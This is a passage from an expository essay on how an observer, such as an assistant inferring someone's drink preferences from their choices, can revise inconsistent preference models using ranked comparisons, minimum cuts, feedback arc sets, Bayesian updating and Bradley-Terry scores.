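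The surrender value has the advantage that the observer can calculate it from the CP-net alone. But a preference can depend on other things without being doubtful. Before the woman in the soup example discovers turmeric, her preference for fish over soup has a surrender value of 0. Afterwards, the preference depends on whether turmeric is available, so its value rises to 1. The observer is now more willing to give up the preference, even though it has learned more precisely when she wants fish.

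The numbers also rank unrelated variables. In the same example, her choice of wine depends on the meal, so it has the value 2, while her preference for coffee over tea has the value 0. If a conflict forced the observer to give up one of the two, it would give up her preference for white wine with fish, even if it had seen her choose that fifty times and coffee over tea only once.

### Ranking the comparisons themselves

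Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, use a separate ranking of the comparisons, which can distinguish between preferences over a single variable. Their old model is one chain of options, such as 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4, whose direct comparisons are those between neighbours. The ranking puts the comparisons most worth keeping at the top, and it may contain ties. To revise the chain, the observer builds a new model:

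1. It starts with the new preference.
2. It adds every old comparison that is not on a cycle with the new preference.
3. It takes the highest-ranked direct comparisons that are on a cycle. If it can add all of them without creating a contradiction, it does so. Otherwise it adds none of them.
4. It repeats step 3 for each lower rank.

In their worked example, the new preference is 3 ≻ 1. Among the earlier preferences, 1 ≻ 2 ranks highest, and 2 ≻ 3 and 3 ≻ 4 tie below it.

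| Stage | Comparisons considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New preference | 3 ≻ 1 | 3 ≻ 1 |
| Not on a cycle | 1 ≻ 4, 2 ≻ 4, 3 ≻ 4 | 4 goes below the rest |
| Top rank | 1 ≻ 2 | 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 4 |
| Next rank | 2 ≻ 3 | rejected, because it would create a cycle |

If 2 ≻ 3 had ranked above 1 ≻ 2, the result would have been 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 4.

If the two had tied, the observer would have considered them together. Adding both would have created a cycle, so it would have added neither and left option 2 unranked relative to options 1 and 3. The 2015 method gives the same cautious result for the drinks.

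Ties in the ranking can also make the observer give up more preferences than the conflict requires. Suppose the new preference is 4 ≻ 1 and the ranking is the same as in the table. After adding 1 ≻ 2, the observer considers the tied preferences 2 ≻ 3 and 3 ≻ 4 together and rejects both, although either would fit without the other. With no ties, it would lose only the lowest-ranked comparison. In the chain of ten drinks where the person takes the last over the first, the observer keeps eight of the nine direct comparisons if the ranking has no ties, and none if all nine are tied.

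Step 2 of the worked example has a problem. The final model contains 2 ≻ 4, which originally followed from 2 ≻ 3 and 3 ≻ 4, but the observer has rejected 2 ≻ 3. This breaks the paper's own requirement that the result contain only the new preference, direct comparisons from the old chain, and whatever follows from these. Under that requirement, 3 ranks above everything else and 1 ranks above 2, but 4 is not ranked against 1 or 2. This result is better for an observer that learns from choices, because the observer has no remaining evidence for 2 ≻ 4.

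Haret and Wallner prove that, under certain conditions, any method that meets their four requirements acts as if it followed a ranking of this kind. An engineer could therefore test a program to find its implicit ranking. For example, revising 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 by 3 ≻ 1 shows whether the program keeps 1 ≻ 2 or 2 ≻ 3.

The theorem doesn't show which ranking is right, and Haret and Wallner say their aim is only to make the choices coherent. They give two simple examples of rankings. The first ranks all comparisons equally, and the second favours comparisons nearer the top of the chain. The second would keep tea ≻ coffee and give up coffee ≻ juice, but only because of where the drinks stand in the old order.

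### The cheapest cut

The assistant has a better basis for a ranking, which is the number of observations behind each comparison. But a ranking alone can waste evidence, because it doesn't add up what the observer loses. Suppose the assistant has these records for another customer, who then takes juice over tea:

| Comparison | Observations |
|---|---|
| milk ≻ juice | 6 |
| tea ≻ coffee | 5 |
| coffee ≻ juice | 4 |
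| coffee ≻ milk | 3 |

If the assistant works down this list, it keeps milk ≻ juice and tea ≻ coffee, then has to reject the other two. This loses seven observations, while giving up tea ≻ coffee alone would have lost five.

Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, uses an example to argue against ranking beliefs in a strict order. A person must give up either one belief or a thousand others, all of about the same value. If the single belief is slightly more valuable than each of the others, the ranking requires keeping it and giving up the thousand. Doyle suggests that a weighted comparison or a vote would be more reasonable.

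For a single new preference, the assistant can make this weighted comparison efficiently. It has to remove a set of arrows, called a *cut*, that includes at least one arrow from every path from tea to juice. If each arrow's weight is the number of observations behind it, the cut with the smallest total weight, or *minimum cut*, loses the least evidence.

The graph with milk has four minimal cuts:

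| Arrows removed | Observations lost | Model after adding juice ≻ tea |
|---|---|---|
| coffee ≻ juice, tea ≻ milk | 2 + 1 = 3 | milk ≻ juice ≻ tea ≻ coffee |
| tea ≻ coffee, tea ≻ milk | 5 + 1 = 6 | coffee and milk above juice, juice above tea |
| coffee ≻ juice, milk ≻ juice | 2 + 4 = 6 | juice above tea, tea above coffee and milk |
| tea ≻ coffee, milk ≻ juice | 5 + 4 = 9 | coffee ≻ juice ≻ tea ≻ milk |

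Each of these cuts removes two arrows, so they tie on the number of deletions. The first is better when we count observations instead, and it leaves the ranking milk ≻ juice ≻ tea ≻ coffee.

When a graph is too large for the assistant to list every cut, it can still find a minimum cut in polynomial time with a standard method that treats the arrows as pipes and their weights as capacities. The assistant first sends as much flow as possible from tea to juice. Here, two units fit through coffee, because the arrow from coffee to juice has a capacity of 2, and one unit fits through milk, because the arrow from tea to milk has a capacity of 1. The assistant then marks every drink it can still reach from tea through spare capacity, which gives tea and coffee. The arrows from marked to unmarked drinks, coffee → juice and tea → milk, form a minimum cut. Their total weight always equals the maximum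 flow, which here is three.

Any ranking with juice above tea must contradict at least one arrow on each path, so the arrows it contradicts form a cut. Such a ranking can therefore agree with at most nine of the twelve earlier observations, and milk ≻ juice ≻ tea ≻ coffee agrees with nine.

Adding up observations makes sense if each is an independent piece of evidence with the same chance of error. In the original model without milk, juice ≻ tea ≻ coffee contradicts two earlier observations and coffee ≻ juice ≻ tea contradicts five. If people depart from their true ranking 20% of the time, each observation is four times as likely under a ranking that agrees with it as under one that contradicts it. The difference of three observations therefore favours juice ≻ tea ≻ coffee by 4³ = 64 to 1.

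That figure assumes that the choices are independent. If the person orders tea mostly out of habit, tea ≻ coffee may need a weight below two, and the cut with the lowest total weight would then remove it instead. If the person has also sometimes chosen coffee over tea, those choices should reduce the weight, so seven choices of tea and two of coffee give the arrow a weight of five.

A minimum cut also favors one set of preferences over another when their weights differ by a single observation, which at the same error rate gives odds of only 4 to 1. The assistant could treat two cuts as tied if their weights differ by less than a set margin. The method also always accepts the new preference, even when that means discarding three earlier observations because of one glass of juice. An observer that might reject weak new evidence therefore needs a separate test for doing so.

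### Preferences that must stay

Evidence can be misleading about which preferences matter most to someone. Mindolin and Chomicki let the person name preferences that the program must not remove.

In the paper's example, Mary ranks five cars from car 1 (her favourite) to car 5. While browsing a dealer's website, she shows equal interest in cars 1, 3 and 5. The dealer wants all three to count among her favourites in stock, so it discards her preference for car 1 over car 3, and her preferences for cars 1, 3 and 4 over car 5. This leaves a path from car 1 to car 3 through car 2, which is out of stock. The dealer can break the path by also giving up either her preference for car 1 over car 2 or her preferences for car 2 over cars 3 and 5. (The paper's version of the second repair also drops car 2 over car 4, which is unnecessary.) If Mary wants to protect her preference for car 2 over car 3,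 only the first repair is possible.

A solution exists whenever the protected preferences, together with everything that follows from them, don't include a preference that the person wants to discard. To find one, the program does the following:

1. It adds to the protected preferences everything that follows from them by transitivity.
2. It checks whether they now include a comparison that it has to discard. If so, it stops.
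3. For each comparison u ≻ y that it has to discard, it looks for a protected comparison u ≻ x where x lies between u and y. It then discards x ≻ y too, because the path from u through x to y has to break and u ≻ x must stay.
4. It applies prefix contraction, which removes the comparisons that start the remaining paths.

Suppose Alice's ranking is apple ≻ pear ≻ orange ≻ banana, and she wants to discard apple ≻ banana but protect apple ≻ pear. Step 3 discards pear ≻ banana. Step 4 then removes apple ≻ orange and pear ≻ orange, because combining either with orange ≻ banana would restore a discarded preference. Only apple ≻ pear and orange ≻ banana remain, so adding banana ≻ apple gives the ranking orange ≻ banana ≻ apple ≻ pear.

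This removes four comparisons, although three would have been enough. Alice could have given up only the preferences for other fruits over bananas, which would also have kept apple ≻ pear. The algorithm's result is minimal only in the sense that she can't restore any part of what it removed. If she protects pear ≻ orange as well, the algorithm finds the smaller solution, and the order is banana, apple, pear, orange. If she also protects orange ≻ banana, there is no solution, because the protected preferences imply apple ≻ banana. She then has to stop protecting one of them or reconsider whether she prefers bananas to apples.

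An observer can combine protection with evidence weights by giving each protected arrow more weight than all the unprotected ones combined. The minimum cut then includes a protected arrow only if there is no other way to break every path. In the milk example, protecting coffee ≻ juice changes the minimum cut to tea ≻ coffee and tea ≻ milk, which raises its total weight from three observations to six.

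Protection gives people direct control, but it is absolute, so a protected preference based on two observations is kept even if that means giving up an unprotected one based on five hundred. It is also demanding, because people may not know in advance which preferences are at risk. The step-by-step use that Mindolin and Chomicki envisage helps because people can add protections after seeing the results.

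### Finding the weights by observation

An assistant that only observes someone has no list of protected preferences, so it has to infer the weights of preferences from behaviour. Counting choices is the simplest way, but a count measures how sure the observer can be of a preference, not how attached the person is to it. The assistant may have seen a vegetarian choose tea over coffee fifty times and turn down meat only once, but the preference about meat is probably the last one the vegetarian would give up.

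The age of the evidence matters too. Suppose the five choices of tea over coffee are a year old and the two choices of coffee over juice are from this week. If the assistant halves each observation's weight every three months, the old choices have a total weight of 5 × (½)⁴ ≈ 0.3 and the recent ones about 2. It would now give up tea ≻ coffee and conclude coffee ≻ juice ≻ tea.

Doyle lists both recent adoption and long standing as reasons to keep a belief. For preferences, recency is the better guide if tastes drift, and long standing is better if people occasionally act out of character. The right half-life depends on how fast the person's tastes change. In Keswani and colleagues' study of kidney allocation, agreement between sessions fell only slightly over about two weeks. If drink preferences are similarly stable, a half-life of a few days would discard good evidence.

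The extra money or effort a person spends to get one option over another is better evidence of how strongly they prefer it than the choice alone. A person who pays twice as much for tea, or walks to a more distant café to get it, probably likes tea better by at least the value of the extra money or effort. A person who takes tea when coffee is equally cheap and close may hardly care which they drink. To use this evidence, the observer needs to know how much money and effort the person thought each option would take, and whether they got anything else in return, such as better chairs at the distant café.

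The assistant can also ask the person. In the original drinks model, "Do you still prefer tea to coffee?" may be enough. If the person says yes, then juice ≻ tea ≻ coffee follows, and the assistant gives up coffee ≻ juice. If the person now prefers coffee, the assistant gives up tea ≻ coffee and can keep coffee ≻ juice.

The assistant can find a wrong comparison with a few questions, even in a long chain. Suppose the person chooses the last of ten drinks over the first, and exactly one of the nine direct comparisons is wrong. The assistant asks whether the first drink still ranks above the fifth. If it does, the wrong comparison lies below the fifth drink; otherwise, it lies above. Each answer roughly halves the number of candidates, so the assistant needs at most four questions. It can also skip a question if it sees the person choose between the two drinks.

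### Does anyone have a complete ranking?

In AGM, entrenchment is a complete ordering, so for any two beliefs, either one is more entrenched or both are equally entrenched. Doyle objects that this requires more information than people usually have. The reasons for keeping a belief are often incomplete. For instance, someone may not know the probability of every belief, and an authority may have no opinion on some of them. The same objection applies to Haret and Wallner's approach, which requires every direct comparison to have a rank.

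Combining several partial criteria doesn't reliably fill the gaps, because the criteria can disagree. Suppose the model is tea ≻ coffee ≻ milk ≻ juice, the person takes juice over tea, and the assistant ranks the three comparisons by recency, frequency and cost:

| Criterion | Keep longest | Middle | Give up first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | tea ≻ coffee | coffee ≻ milk | milk ≻ juice |
| Frequency | coffee ≻ milk | milk ≻ juice | tea ≻ coffee |
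| Cost | milk ≻ juice | tea ≻ coffee | coffee ≻ milk |

Two of the three criteria favour keeping tea ≻ coffee over keeping coffee ≻ milk. Two favour coffee ≻ milk over milk ≻ juice, and two favour milk ≻ juice over tea ≻ coffee. A majority vote therefore produces a cycle and doesn't settle which preference the assistant should give up.

Doyle reports a general result of this kind that he proved with Michael Wellman, based on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. If there are more than two alternatives, no rule for combining partial criteria can meet all of these conditions:

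- It works for any set of criteria and always gives a consistent ranking.
- It ranks one alternative above another if some criterion does and none disagrees.
- Its ranking of two alternatives depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always decides.
- It compares any two alternatives that at least one criterion compares.

An observer could rank preferences by recency and use frequency only to break ties, but this makes recency a dictator in the theorem's sense, and Doyle expects such fixed orders to need constant correction by hand. Numerical weights also avoid the theorem, which applies to criteria that only rank alternatives. Counting each observation for less as it ages combines frequency and recency without creating cycles. But the observer then has to decide how many old observations equal one new one, and the data may not settle that.

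But the observer often needs much less than a complete ranking. In the milk example, the assistant has to give up one comparison on each path, so it only needs to know which comparison on each path has less support. If tea ≻ coffee has more support than coffee ≻ juice, and milk ≻ juice has more support than tea ≻ milk, it gives up coffee ≻ juice and tea ≻ milk. The four comparisons form six pairs, but the assistant needs to judge only two of them because it never has to compare evidence across the two paths.

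Doyle has no objection in principle to a partial ordering, under which more than one revision may count as best. He finds this harmless when nobody has a relevant reason to rank the alternatives, but not when such reasons exist and the method fails to use them. The 2015 method has this fault when it treats five observations and two as a tie.

When several revisions still tie for best, Doyle thinks a person should be free to pick any of them. He criticises the cautious policy of keeping only what they all share, because the result is usually worse than any of them. For example, if two beliefs are equally entrenched and one must be given up, the cautious policy gives up both.

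This argument is stronger for someone revising their own beliefs than for an observer modelling another person. If the assistant picks at random, it can't later distinguish its guess about coffee from a conclusion supported by evidence, whereas leaving the position of coffee open shows what it still needs to ask about. If it has to serve a drink before it can ask, it can guess without recording the guess as a preference.

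## Several contradictions at once, and revisions in sequence

An assistant that goes through a month of drink orders in one sitting may find several contradictions at once. When there is only one new preference, a minimum cut quickly finds the repair with the lowest total weight. When there are several, the best way to resolve one contradiction depends on how the assistant resolves the others.

### Removing several preferences together

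Suppose the model is tea ≻ coffee ≻ juice, and the person then chooses coffee over tea and juice over tea. The assistant has to give up both tea ≻ coffee and tea ≻ juice, which Alechina and colleagues call contraction by a set. As with a single preference, a minimal contraction keeps as many comparisons from the closed set as possible, but the comparisons it keeps must not imply any preference in the set X being given up.

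Contracting by one preference at a time can remove too much. Suppose the assistant has learned tea ≻ coffee, coffee ≻ juice and tea ≻ juice, and must remove tea ≻ juice and tea ≻ coffee. If it starts with tea ≻ juice, the algorithm also removes coffee ≻ juice, because tea ≻ coffee and coffee ≻ juice together imply tea ≻ juice. The assistant then removes tea ≻ coffee, which leaves no preferences. Removing only tea ≻ juice and tea ≻ coffee would have been enough, and would have kept coffee ≻ juice.

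The assistant could have avoided this loss by starting with tea ≻ coffee, because that would have removed the path through coffee before the assistant reached tea ≻ juice. But a good order isn't always so easy to find. Alechina and colleagues note that the number of combinations to consider may grow exponentially with the size of X.

### Why the general problem is hard

Minimal contraction by a set has been proved NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely. The proof uses the minimum multicut problem. Given a network of roads and a list of pairs of towns, the task is to close as few roads as possible so that no route connects the two towns in any pair. This is hard even when every town has a road to every other.

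The road problem becomes a problem about preferences if each town is an option and each road is a statement of indifference between the two towns it connects. Indifference is transitive, so a ∼ b follows from the remaining statements exactly when a route still connects a and b. The pairs of towns in the road problem are the indifferences to give up. A fast method for contraction would therefore solve the road problem quickly too.

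This proof doesn't cover models that contain only strict preferences. A related result about revising those models starts from the *feedback arc set* problem, which is to remove the fewest arrows from a directed graph so that no cycle remains. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that this problem is NP-hard.

Any directed graph can be turned into a preference revision problem by splitting each point into an entrance and an exit. Each original arrow becomes an old preference, running from the exit of one point to the entrance of another. No two old preferences join end to end, so they are consistent and imply nothing further. The new preferences rank each entrance above its own exit, which turns each cycle in the original graph into a cycle of alternating old and new preferences. If the observer has to accept all the new preferences, giving up the fewest old ones needed to restore consistency solves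 the feedback arc set problem for the original graph.

### A special case that needs a correction

Alechina and colleagues also describe a fast method for what they call an *uncoupled* set. The strict preferences in such a set fall into groups that share no options, and each group contains every comparison in some chain. The method handles the groups one by one and takes time proportional to the number of preferences in X multiplied by the number of options. The researchers argue that the order of the groups doesn't matter because no two groups ever require removing the same preference.

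This isn't always true. Suppose Alice ranks apple ≻ pear ≻ orange ≻ banana and wants to give up apple ≻ orange and pear ≻ banana. These preferences have no fruit in common, so they form an uncoupled set. Giving up either one alone takes two removals, so the published theorem gives four. But pear ≻ orange helps to derive both, so Alice only needs to remove it and the two unwanted preferences, three in total.

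The theorem also fails for longer chains. The chain tea ≻ coffee ≻ juice contains three comparisons, so the assistant has to remove three to give them all up, but the formula gives two.

The method is safe under the stricter condition that each group is a single comparison and no comparison is used to derive more than one unwanted preference. For example, the assistant can separately give up one preference about drinks and one about desserts if the model doesn't compare drinks with desserts.

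### Removing the least evidence

Contradictions also interact when the assistant counts observations. Suppose it has these records:

| Comparison | Observations |
|---|---|
| tea ≻ coffee | 2 |
| coffee ≻ juice | 3 |
| juice ≻ water | 2 |

The person then chooses juice over tea and water over coffee. If the assistant finds a minimum cut for each choice in turn, it gives up tea ≻ coffee and then juice ≻ water, losing four observations. Giving up coffee ≻ juice alone would resolve both contradictions and lose only three.

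To find the best joint repair, the assistant can put all the old and new comparisons in one graph and look for the feedback arc set with the smallest total weight. This method treats new evidence the same way as old. In the original drinks example, the arrows on the cycle have weights of 5, 2 and 1, so the assistant would discard the new preference, juice ≻ tea, which has the lowest weight. If it has already decided to accept that preference, it can give the arrow a large weight to protect it, as it would for an old preference that must stay.

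Economists face a similar problem when they test whether a shopper's purchases fit a consistent set of preferences. The *Houtman-Maks index*, which Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed in 1985, is the size of the largest consistent subset of observed choices, often given as a share of the total. For the eight drink choices it is seven out of eight, or 0.875.

When every choice is between two options, computing the index is the same as finding the lightest feedback arc set. The two differ for larger menus. For example, a person who takes juice when tea, coffee and milk are also available provides three comparisons. The index keeps or drops all three together, while a feedback arc set can drop only juice ≻ tea. That makes sense if the person didn't notice the tea, but if they just grabbed the nearest glass, it makes sense to drop the whole choice.

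### How large a graph an observer can repair exactly

Every cycle lies within a group of options that can all reach one another by following arrows, so the observer can repair each group separately rather than the whole model at once. These groups are often much smaller than the model. A model of a thousand films may have no group larger than a dozen.

For one group, the observer can avoid trying every ranking by solving smaller problems first. To find the ranking of a subset that contradicts arrows with the lowest total weight, the observer tries each option in last place, adds the weight of the arrows from that option to the rest to the lowest total already found for ranking the rest, and keeps the smallest sum. Twenty options have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings but only about a million subsets, which a computer can handle easily. Thirty options have more than a billion subsets, which is close to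 the practical limit of this method.

In 1984, Martin Grötschel, Michael Jünger and Gerhard Reinelt used a more specialised method to solve an equivalent problem exactly for economic tables with up to 60 sectors. In 2021, Ali Baharev and colleagues published another for graphs with relatively few arrows. It starts with a handful of cycles and finds the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks them. If a cycle remains in the graph, the method adds it to the list and repeats. An exact repair is therefore realistic for many models of one person's tastes, even though the general problem is hard.

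### Repairing a whole graph by the fewest edits

*Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous niplav, proposes changing an inconsistent preference graph into a complete ranking with as few edits as possible, where each edit adds or deletes one arrow. The code tries every possible ranking, counts the edits needed to reach it, and returns one with the lowest count.

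One test graph has seven options and seven arrows, five of which form a cycle:

- a → b → c → d
- c → e → f → g → b

The code returned the order a, b, c, d, e, f, g, as niplav had expected. But a second version, which returns every ranking tied for best, found 49. The first version had tried the rankings in alphabetical order and kept the first of these 49, so its answer depended on the names of the options.

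The number of edits follows a simple formula. A complete ranking of n options has n(n − 1)/2 arrows. If the graph starts with m arrows, none of them from an option to itself, and the repair deletes r of them, then

edits = n(n − 1)/2 − m + 2r

For the test graph, this gives 21 − 7 + 2 = 16 edits, one deletion and 15 additions. Since n and m are fixed, minimising the edits means minimising the deletions. The author's longer follow-up, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, proves that the method amounts to removing a minimum feedback arc set and then listing every ranking that fits the remaining arrows. It also proves that finding even one best ranking is NP-hard.

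A commenter on niplav's draft suggested that the program could treat a deletion as 1.5 times worse than an addition. With that penalty, the best repair would still be the one with the fewest deletions. Penalties affect the choice of repair only if they differ between arrows, as the number of observations does. Another suggestion was that repairs draw on people's preferences about their own preferences, which could also supply penalties that differ between arrows.

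The follow-up checked every graph with up to five options, including graphs with arrows in both directions between two options:

| Options | Average number of best rankings | Graphs with only one best ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |

In a sample of 1,580 graphs with seven options, the average was 36. For three options, a count by hand confirms that 144 graphs have a single best ranking. These figures treat every graph as equally likely, so they don't show how often real preferences produce ties.

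Many ties arise because the method requires a complete ranking. If the only known preference is for tea over coffee, the method produces three tied rankings, with juice at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. An observer can avoid these guesses by deleting the arrows that cause cycles and leaving unknown preferences unranked.

The method also ignores the amount of evidence behind each arrow. Suppose tea ≻ coffee lies on two cycles, one through juice and one through milk. Deleting this arrow breaks both cycles, so the method deletes it even if the assistant has seen the person choose tea over coffee fifty times and every other choice only once. If arrows were weighted by their number of observations, the assistant would keep tea ≻ coffee and delete one arrow from each cycle, losing only two observations.

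The follow-up turns to HodgeRank, a faster alternative by Jiang and colleagues. It gives each option a score so that the differences between scores fit the arrows as closely as possible, and it runs in polynomial time. But three drinks in a simple cycle all receive the same score, so the method treats them as equal instead of choosing among the three best rankings.

The result depends on whether the program receives the recorded comparisons or their transitive closure. If three drinks form a cycle, the closure ranks every drink above every other, so all six possible rankings tie, whereas only three tie under the recorded comparisons. Alechina and colleagues' definition of revision by a set has this problem because it first computes the closure of the old and new preferences together. The observer should repair the recorded comparisons before computing the closure.

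### When the order changes the model

An observer that revises its model after every choice can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose it keeps only what all the best repairs share, as the 2015 method of Cadilhac and colleagues does. It sees three choices that together form a cycle:

| First two observations | Model so far | Last observation | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea ≻ coffee, coffee ≻ juice | tea ≻ coffee ≻ juice | juice ≻ tea | juice ≻ tea |
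| coffee ≻ juice, juice ≻ tea | coffee ≻ juice ≻ tea | tea ≻ coffee | tea ≻ coffee |
| juice ≻ tea, tea ≻ coffee | juice ≻ tea ≻ coffee | coffee ≻ juice | coffee ≻ juice |

The three choices can arrive in six orders, but swapping the first two observations makes no difference, so these orders lead to three models. Each model contains only the last observation.

A careless choice can also cause errors after the person goes back to choosing what they prefer. Suppose the true ranking is tea ≻ coffee ≻ juice, and one careless choice has reduced the model to juice ≻ tea. The person then chooses tea over coffee, which gives juice ≻ tea ≻ coffee. When they next choose coffee over juice, the assistant finds a conflict and keeps only coffee ≻ juice. It recovers the true ranking only when it sees them choose tea over coffee again.

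Keeping several candidate rankings reduces the loss, but the order of the observations still matters. With the distance that Haret and Wallner use, each order in the table leaves two candidates. Both agree with the last observation, and each agrees with one of the earlier two, so changing which observation comes last changes the pair.

Even with weights, the result can depend on the order of the evidence if the observer permanently discards what it gives up. Take the original eight drink choices, and suppose the assistant always accepts the latest one and discards the conflicting choices with the least total weight. If the choice of juice over tea comes last, the assistant discards the two choices of coffee over juice and ends with juice ≻ tea ≻ coffee. If the juice choice comes first and the five choices of tea over coffee follow, the next choice of coffee over juice makes the assistant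 discard juice ≻ tea. It then ends with tea ≻ coffee ≻ juice, which puts juice last instead of first.

### Should later evidence count for more?

The order of the evidence should matter if tastes change. Cadilhac and colleagues give the example of people who give up meat for their health and eventually lose their taste for bacon. But if a person's ranking is stable and they sometimes choose carelessly, a mistake is as likely to come last as first.

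Two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, discussed by Cadilhac and colleagues, complicate the idea that later preferences are better. In the first, a person is excited about booking an expensive holiday but may feel differently in the morning, so it seems wise to wait and trust the later preference. In the second, a person at a market thinks the goods are overpriced, but persistent sellers may talk them into buying, so it seems wise to trust the earlier preference. Both cases involve a 50% chance that the person's preference will change, and Spohn argues that a standard decision tree represents them identically.

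The cause of a change in preference matters to an observer as well as its date. Giving older choices less weight at least accounts for the time between choices, whereas a rule that always accepts the latest choice treats a gap of ten minutes the same as a gap of ten years.

### Why some methods cannot simply be repeated

A revision method can produce a result that it can't revise again. Haret and Wallner's 2021 method starts with a complete ranking, but ties in importance can leave an option unranked. The method can't start from this incomplete result because it defines direct comparisons as those between neighbours in a complete ranking.

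Haret and Wallner suggest ranking the comparisons without ties, so that the result is again a complete ranking. This doesn't always work when new preferences arrive in a batch. Suppose Alice ranks apple ≻ pear ≻ orange ≻ banana and then learns that she prefers oranges to apples and bananas to pears. She considers apple ≻ pear the most important of her old direct comparisons, followed by orange ≻ banana and then pear ≻ orange. The method keeps the first two and rejects the third. Orange is now at the top and pear at the bottom, but the result doesn't rank apple against banana.

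Even when the result is complete, the method has a further problem, because it assigns the importance of each comparison from the current ranking alone. It therefore treats two people with the same ranking of drinks the same way, even if the assistant has seen one choose five hundred times and the other only three. AGM has a similar gap, because it uses entrenchment to revise beliefs but doesn't specify how entrenched the revised beliefs are. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl's 1997 work on repeated revision addresses this by imposing conditions on how the ordering changes.

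### Keeping the observations and recomputing

The assistant can avoid most of these problems by storing every observation and rebuilding the model from the full record each time. If it looks for the lightest feedback arc set and breaks ties by a fixed rule, the same observations give the same model in any order. For the eight drink choices, the result is always tea ≻ coffee ≻ juice. Updating probabilities can also be independent of order.

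The rejected choice of juice over tea stays in the record. If the person makes the same choice twice more, three observations support juice ≻ tea and two support coffee ≻ juice, so the model changes to juice ≻ tea ≻ coffee. If the person says outright that they now prefer juice, the assistant can give that statement a larger weight and change the model immediately. The assistant can also use the dates in the record to give old evidence less weight.

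Keeping the record makes mistakes easier to correct. Suppose the assistant learns that the café had no juice both times the person took coffee. It deletes those two comparisons, and the next computation gives juice ≻ tea ≻ coffee with no conflict. An assistant that had kept only its revised model might already have discarded juice ≻ tea and be unable to recover it.

Recomputing takes more work than a single revision, but a new arrow requires a new search only if it lies on a cycle, and that search covers only the options that can reach one another. When two repairs have nearly equal weight, one more choice of juice may reverse several predictions, so a margin for ties is as useful here as it is with minimum cuts.

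## Weighing the evidence instead of retracting preferences

An observer that stores every observation can treat each choice as evidence that might be wrong, and use the whole record to decide how strongly to believe each comparison. When a choice contradicts a preference, the observer can then lower its confidence in that preference instead of deleting it. For example, if the person chooses juice once, the assistant becomes less sure of tea ≻ juice but keeps it in the model.

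### Spreading belief over rankings

Suppose the assistant starts by giving equal probability to all six possible rankings of tea, coffee and juice, and assumes that any choice has a 10% chance of going against the person's preference. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the probability of each ranking by 0.9 for every choice that agrees with it and by 0.1 for every choice that contradicts it, then rescales the six results so that they add up to 1.

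The record has five choices of tea over coffee and two of coffee over juice. The last four columns give the probability of each ranking after those seven choices, and then after one, two and three choices of juice over tea.

| Ranking | Earlier choices contradicted | Before any juice choice | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea, coffee, juice | 0 | 97.6% | 89.0% | 49.7% | 10.0% |
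| juice, tea, coffee | 2 | 1.2% | 9.9% | 49.7% | 89.8% |
| tea, juice, coffee | 2 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| the three with coffee above tea | 5 or 7 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first juice choice raises the probability of juice ≻ tea from about 1.2% to about 9.9%, but tea ≻ coffee ≻ juice is still by far the best ranking. After the second juice choice, the two leading rankings tie because each contradicts two choices. After the third, juice ranks first.

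Weighing the evidence also lowers confidence mainly in comparisons with little support. After the first juice choice, the probability of coffee ≻ juice drops from 97.6% to 89.0%, while tea ≻ coffee remains above 99.9%. A minimum cut would also select coffee ≻ juice, but would delete it instead of lowering its probability.

Cadilhac and colleagues define revision so that it accepts juice ≻ tea outright after one glass of juice. Bayes' rule does the same if the assistant treats the choice as certain evidence, because that rules out every ranking with tea above juice. The ranking juice, tea, coffee then gets 99.9% of the remaining probability. The two approaches therefore differ in how much they trust a single choice. The assistant can also trust some evidence more than the rest. If the person says "I've gone off tea" and the assistant gives that statement a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the probability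 of juice ≻ tea rises from 1.2% to 92%.

The 10% error rate is a guess. At 20%, one juice choice would raise the probability of juice ≻ tea to 19% instead of 9.9%. The tie would still come at the second juice choice, because the error rate affects how sure the assistant is, not which ranking is more likely.

No ranking on the list contains a cycle, but the assistant can reintroduce one by turning its probabilities into a list of comparisons. Suppose it has seen one choice each of tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. Three rankings contradict one of these choices and the other three contradict two, so tea ≻ coffee, coffee ≻ juice and juice ≻ tea each have a probability of 19/30, or about 63%. If the assistant records the likelier comparison for each pair, the result is a cycle. To avoid this, it should keep the probabilities or pick one whole ranking.

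The other drawback is the number of rankings, which is already 3.6 million for ten drinks. Programs can work with a random sample of rankings, but it is simpler to give each option a number, as most learned models of preference do.

### Scores instead of rankings

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each option a score r and assumes that

P(a over b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

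Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An option that leads by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Unlike the fixed error rate above, this model allows for more mistakes between options that are close in value.

Developers use the same formula to train reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the network to make their choices as probable as possible. The formula is a special case of what alignment researchers call Boltzmann rationality. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object, as Evans and colleagues did, that such models leave out systematic errors.

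A set of scores can't represent a cycle, such as one observation each of a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a. The best-fitting scores make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Each option won one of its two comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are equal. The three score differences around the cycle must add up to zero, so unequal scores that make one choice more likely make another less likely, and the probability of all three together falls. That probability is 12.5% with equal scores and 6.4% with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

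Like HodgeRank, the model represents the person as indifferent, even though they showed three strict preferences. It would represent someone who picks drinks at random the same way.

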